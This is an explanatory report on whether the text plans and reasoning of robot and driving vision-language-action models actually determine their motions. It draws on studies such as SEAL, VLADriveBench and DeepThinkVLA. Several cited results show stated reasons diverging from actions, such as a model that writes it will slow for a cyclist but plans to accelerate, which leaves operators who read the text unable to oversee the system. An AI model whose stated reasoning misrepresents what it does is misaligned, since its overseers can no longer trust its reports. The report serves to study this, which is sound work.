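On familiar tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, the text plans were 100% accurate after training on the smallest of the three datasets. Most of the failures came from the actions, so an operator could have correctly approved every plan without preventing any of those failures.

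SEAL succeeded in 94% to 97% of trials on familiar tasks, depending on the training data. Its success rate stayed above 91% when Wu and colleagues reworded the instructions or described the objects differently. When they changed the camera viewpoint and background, it fell to 45%, still the best result among the methods they compared.

Ten candidate motions should do better than that if they succeed or fail independently. If each had a 30% chance of working, at least one would work 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But all ten come from one model looking at one image. If a new camera angle makes the model misjudge where the mug is, all ten may miss on the same side, and no choice among them will help. GPT-4o can also pick a bad candidate, and Wu and colleagues say it has trouble with fine contact between gripper and object and with partly hidden objects.

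SEAL's reliance on a simulator is a bigger obstacle to using it in a kitchen. All the experiments ran in simulation, and copies of the same simulator predicted the results, so the predictions were about as accurate as they could be. A real robot would need a detailed digital copy of the room or a learned model that predicts what the camera will see. Wu and colleagues suggest both options but did not test them, and such predictions contain errors, as the generated videos in an earlier section showed.

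SEAL also evaluates only the end of a motion, so it could approve one that swings close to someone's face on the way to the mug.

Wu and colleagues call the mismatch between text and result a lack of faithfulness. This report uses the word differently, to mean that the text influenced the motion, since a motion can match a text that had no influence on it. In SEAL, the text has some influence. If it were about the blue mug, GPT-4o would search the motions proposed by the VLA for one that ends with the blue mug, though there might not be one.

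### Reasons that help and reasons that are faithful

Most of the work on unfaithful plans is about self-driving cars, where the stated plan and the motion can also disagree. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied driving models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre and then output a path for the next few seconds.

They call reasoning functional if it improves the driving, and faithful if it reflects how the model chose the path. Reasoning can be functional without being faithful. For example, learning to write about obstacles might make a model better at detecting them, and so improve its driving, even if the part that computes the path never uses the sentences.

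The team compared versions of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's driving VLA, from before and after a round of reinforcement learning to see whether the stated reasons and the planned motion go together. For 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the two versions gave substantially different reasons and whether those reasons fitted the scene. The team separately measured how far each planned path was from the expert driver's.

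The later version's sideways error fell most reliably when its reasons were also better. But it often fell when neither version's reasons fitted the scene, and even when the earlier version's reasons were better, so improved driving is poor evidence of improved reasoning. The comparison can't show whether the reasons determined the paths, because nobody changed a reason to see whether the path changed.

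The direct test would be to change the text and see whether the motion changes with it. In Foutter and colleagues' example, someone overwrites the manoeuvre "lane keeping" with "turn right" and leaves everything else unchanged. If the text determines the path, the path must now turn right. In terms of the policy π(a | o, z) from the previous section, if changing the text z never changes the probabilities of the actions, the text plays no part in choosing them.

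### Why agreement doesn't prove influence

Foutter and colleagues consider the overwriting test impractical to train on directly, so they train for consistency instead. They check five pairs:

- the camera image and the scene description
- the scene description and the justification
- the justification and the manoeuvre
- the manoeuvre and the path
- the justification and the path

A run counts as consistent only if all five pairs agree.

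Consistency is necessary for faithfulness in their strict sense, in which each stage depends only on the one before it. If the path came from the words "turn right" and nothing else, it would turn right. A path that goes straight on shows that something besides the words had a say. (The argument assumes a judge who recognises every inconsistency.)

A stated plan can match the motion without determining it, because both can have a common cause. For example, two robots that handle mugs might each be in front of a closed fridge. In one robot the text determines the motion, while in the other a text module and a motion module both work from the camera image and neither uses the other's output.

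| Text on the screen | Robot that uses the text | Robot that uses only the image |
|---|---|---|
| Its own: "open the fridge" | Reaches for the door handle | Reaches for the door handle |
| Replaced with "pick up the mug" | Reaches for the mug | Reaches for the door handle |

The two robots differ only in the second row. An operator who watched a thousand ordinary runs of either one would see the text and motion agree every time.

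Foutter and colleagues trained the driving model with rewards from a model called Pinocchio, which scores each of the five pairs for agreement. They trained Pinocchio on judgements from Google's Gemini. The table shows the share of runs that passed all five checks on new driving data from two countries. All the models first learned from examples with written reasons, and those in the last three rows were then also trained with a reward.

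| Reward | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| Accurate path | 43.4% | 47.4% |
| Reasoning like the expert examples | 57.5% | 62.4% |
| Accurate path and consistency | 61.4% | 64.8% |

Path error in Germany, however, was about 4% higher than with the reward for accuracy alone. Some of the gain may reflect Gemini's biases, since Gemini also did the final scoring. In a check of 100 runs, its judgments matched the majority of four human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the pair.

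The team also used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 driving scenes. In one scene, the model trained with only the accuracy reward wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist but then planned to speed up, an error that someone reading only the text would have missed.

The model with the consistency reward responded properly in both its reasons and its path in 7.6% of these scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, which Foutter and colleagues describe as 1.6 times as good. The test also changed the scene rather than the text, so if a new cyclist alters both the reason and the path, the image may have altered each separately.

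### What happened when researchers replaced the text

*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did replace the text in simulated driving. It first measured how often each model's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed was compatible with what the car did. The driving model ORION did best, with 74% to 100% agreement depending on the situation. Alpamayo 1.5's agreement fell as low as 13% as it approached a stopped car, partly because it braked early and was still writing about slowing down when the car was barely moving.

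Replacing the text reversed the order. The researchers took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it at every step on an empty road. The model then planned to cover less distance in 82% of the steps, by 0.44 m on average over three seconds. ORION's path depended on the text but not on its meaning, since the same words in random order shortened the distance by 0.43 m and a text that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 m.

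Alpamayo 1.5 did respond to the meaning of the inserted text. When the text described a car ahead on a road with no car, the model drove 20 m less in six seconds than it otherwise would have. A text about a nonexistent pedestrian reduced the distance by 15 m. When the researchers reinserted each model's own text as a control, nothing changed, so the insertion itself wasn't the cause. However, the simulator's images were unfamiliar to Alpamayo, and it may have relied on the text more than it would on a real road, so Nguyen and colleagues treat the distances as upper limits.

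Karnik and colleagues ran the same kind of test on DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm model, over 100 simulated episodes for each version of the text.

| Text given to the model | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| Actions reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the test could have missed an effect of up to about ten points. The text had some effect, since the gripper commands changed in 19% to 27% of the edited action chunks, but the changes didn't match what the words said.

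A larger set of runs showed a similar mismatch in the gripper. After the model wrote that it would grasp or release something, the fingers moved as stated 9% of the time, moved the opposite way 15% of the time and hardly moved in the remaining 76%. Many of the cases without movement may be harmless, because the hand could still have been moving toward the object. The opposite movements are harder to explain. When the model wrote that it would release something, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

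The most discouraging result for an operator is that correcting the text may not improve the robot's performance. When Karnik and colleagues corrected it automatically during the run, the share of correct statements about the grasp rose from 69% to 90%, but task success went from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 episodes. The outcome depends on the model, since the same method reduced Alpamayo's collisions on difficult driving routes from 15.3% to 10.7%. RT-H, the robot with movement phrases, also did better when people corrected it, which is evidence that its phrases influence the arm.

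How much the reasoning text affects the motion also depends on the task. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave DeepThinkVLA wrong instructions in a scene where only words could identify the goal, and correct reasoning text recovered 47.8 percentage points of the lost success. If there is only one mug on the counter, the image may be enough to determine what the arm does. A fair test of the mug robot's text therefore needs two mugs, one white and one blue, so that the text can affect which one the arm reaches for.

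*ARC* (2026) gives a possible reason why text often has little effect on a robot's actions. In the robot models it examined, the part that outputs actions attended mostly to the image and little to the written reasoning. The reasoning's share of attention grew when a model was trained on texts that connect the current situation, the intended effect and the action. Attention shows where a network takes information from but not how it uses that information, so this is weaker evidence than tests that replace the text.

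### A picture that the robot doesn't use

The same test works for image subgoals. SuSIE's policy receives the generated picture as its goal, so if we replace a picture of the gripper holding the white mug with one of it holding the blue mug, the robot should reach for the blue mug.

*Enfold* (Zeng, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns the current image and the instruction into an internal representation that people can't read. The action module computes the motion directly from this representation. A video generator can also use it to draw the future scene, but only for people to look at, so changing the drawing would not change the motion. Leaving the generator out of the control loop saves time, and Enfold needs 134 milliseconds per chunk of actions, compared with 493 for a similar system called Fast-WAM.

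Zeng and colleagues show a person moving a plate while the robot is putting it away, and rearranging a towel while the robot is folding it. The predicted pictures and the robot's movements both changed to fit the new situation. This suggests that the robot wasn't replaying a memorised motion, though the evidence consists of examples, not counts. It doesn't suggest that the pictures guided the arm, because the pictures and movements came from the same updated representation, like the text and motion of the second mug robot.

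A picture that has no influence on the robot's actions can still predict them well, and the shared representation gives some reason to expect that here. But the generator also receives the camera image and the instruction directly, and it starts from random noise, so it might draw the mug safely on the shelf when the action module is about to leave it hanging over the edge.

Zeng and colleagues report that the internal representation made the predicted frames more accurate on a standard benchmark. To find out whether an operator could rely on these frames, someone would have to save each one before the robot moves and compare it with the camera image afterwards, starting with the runs in which the mug falls.
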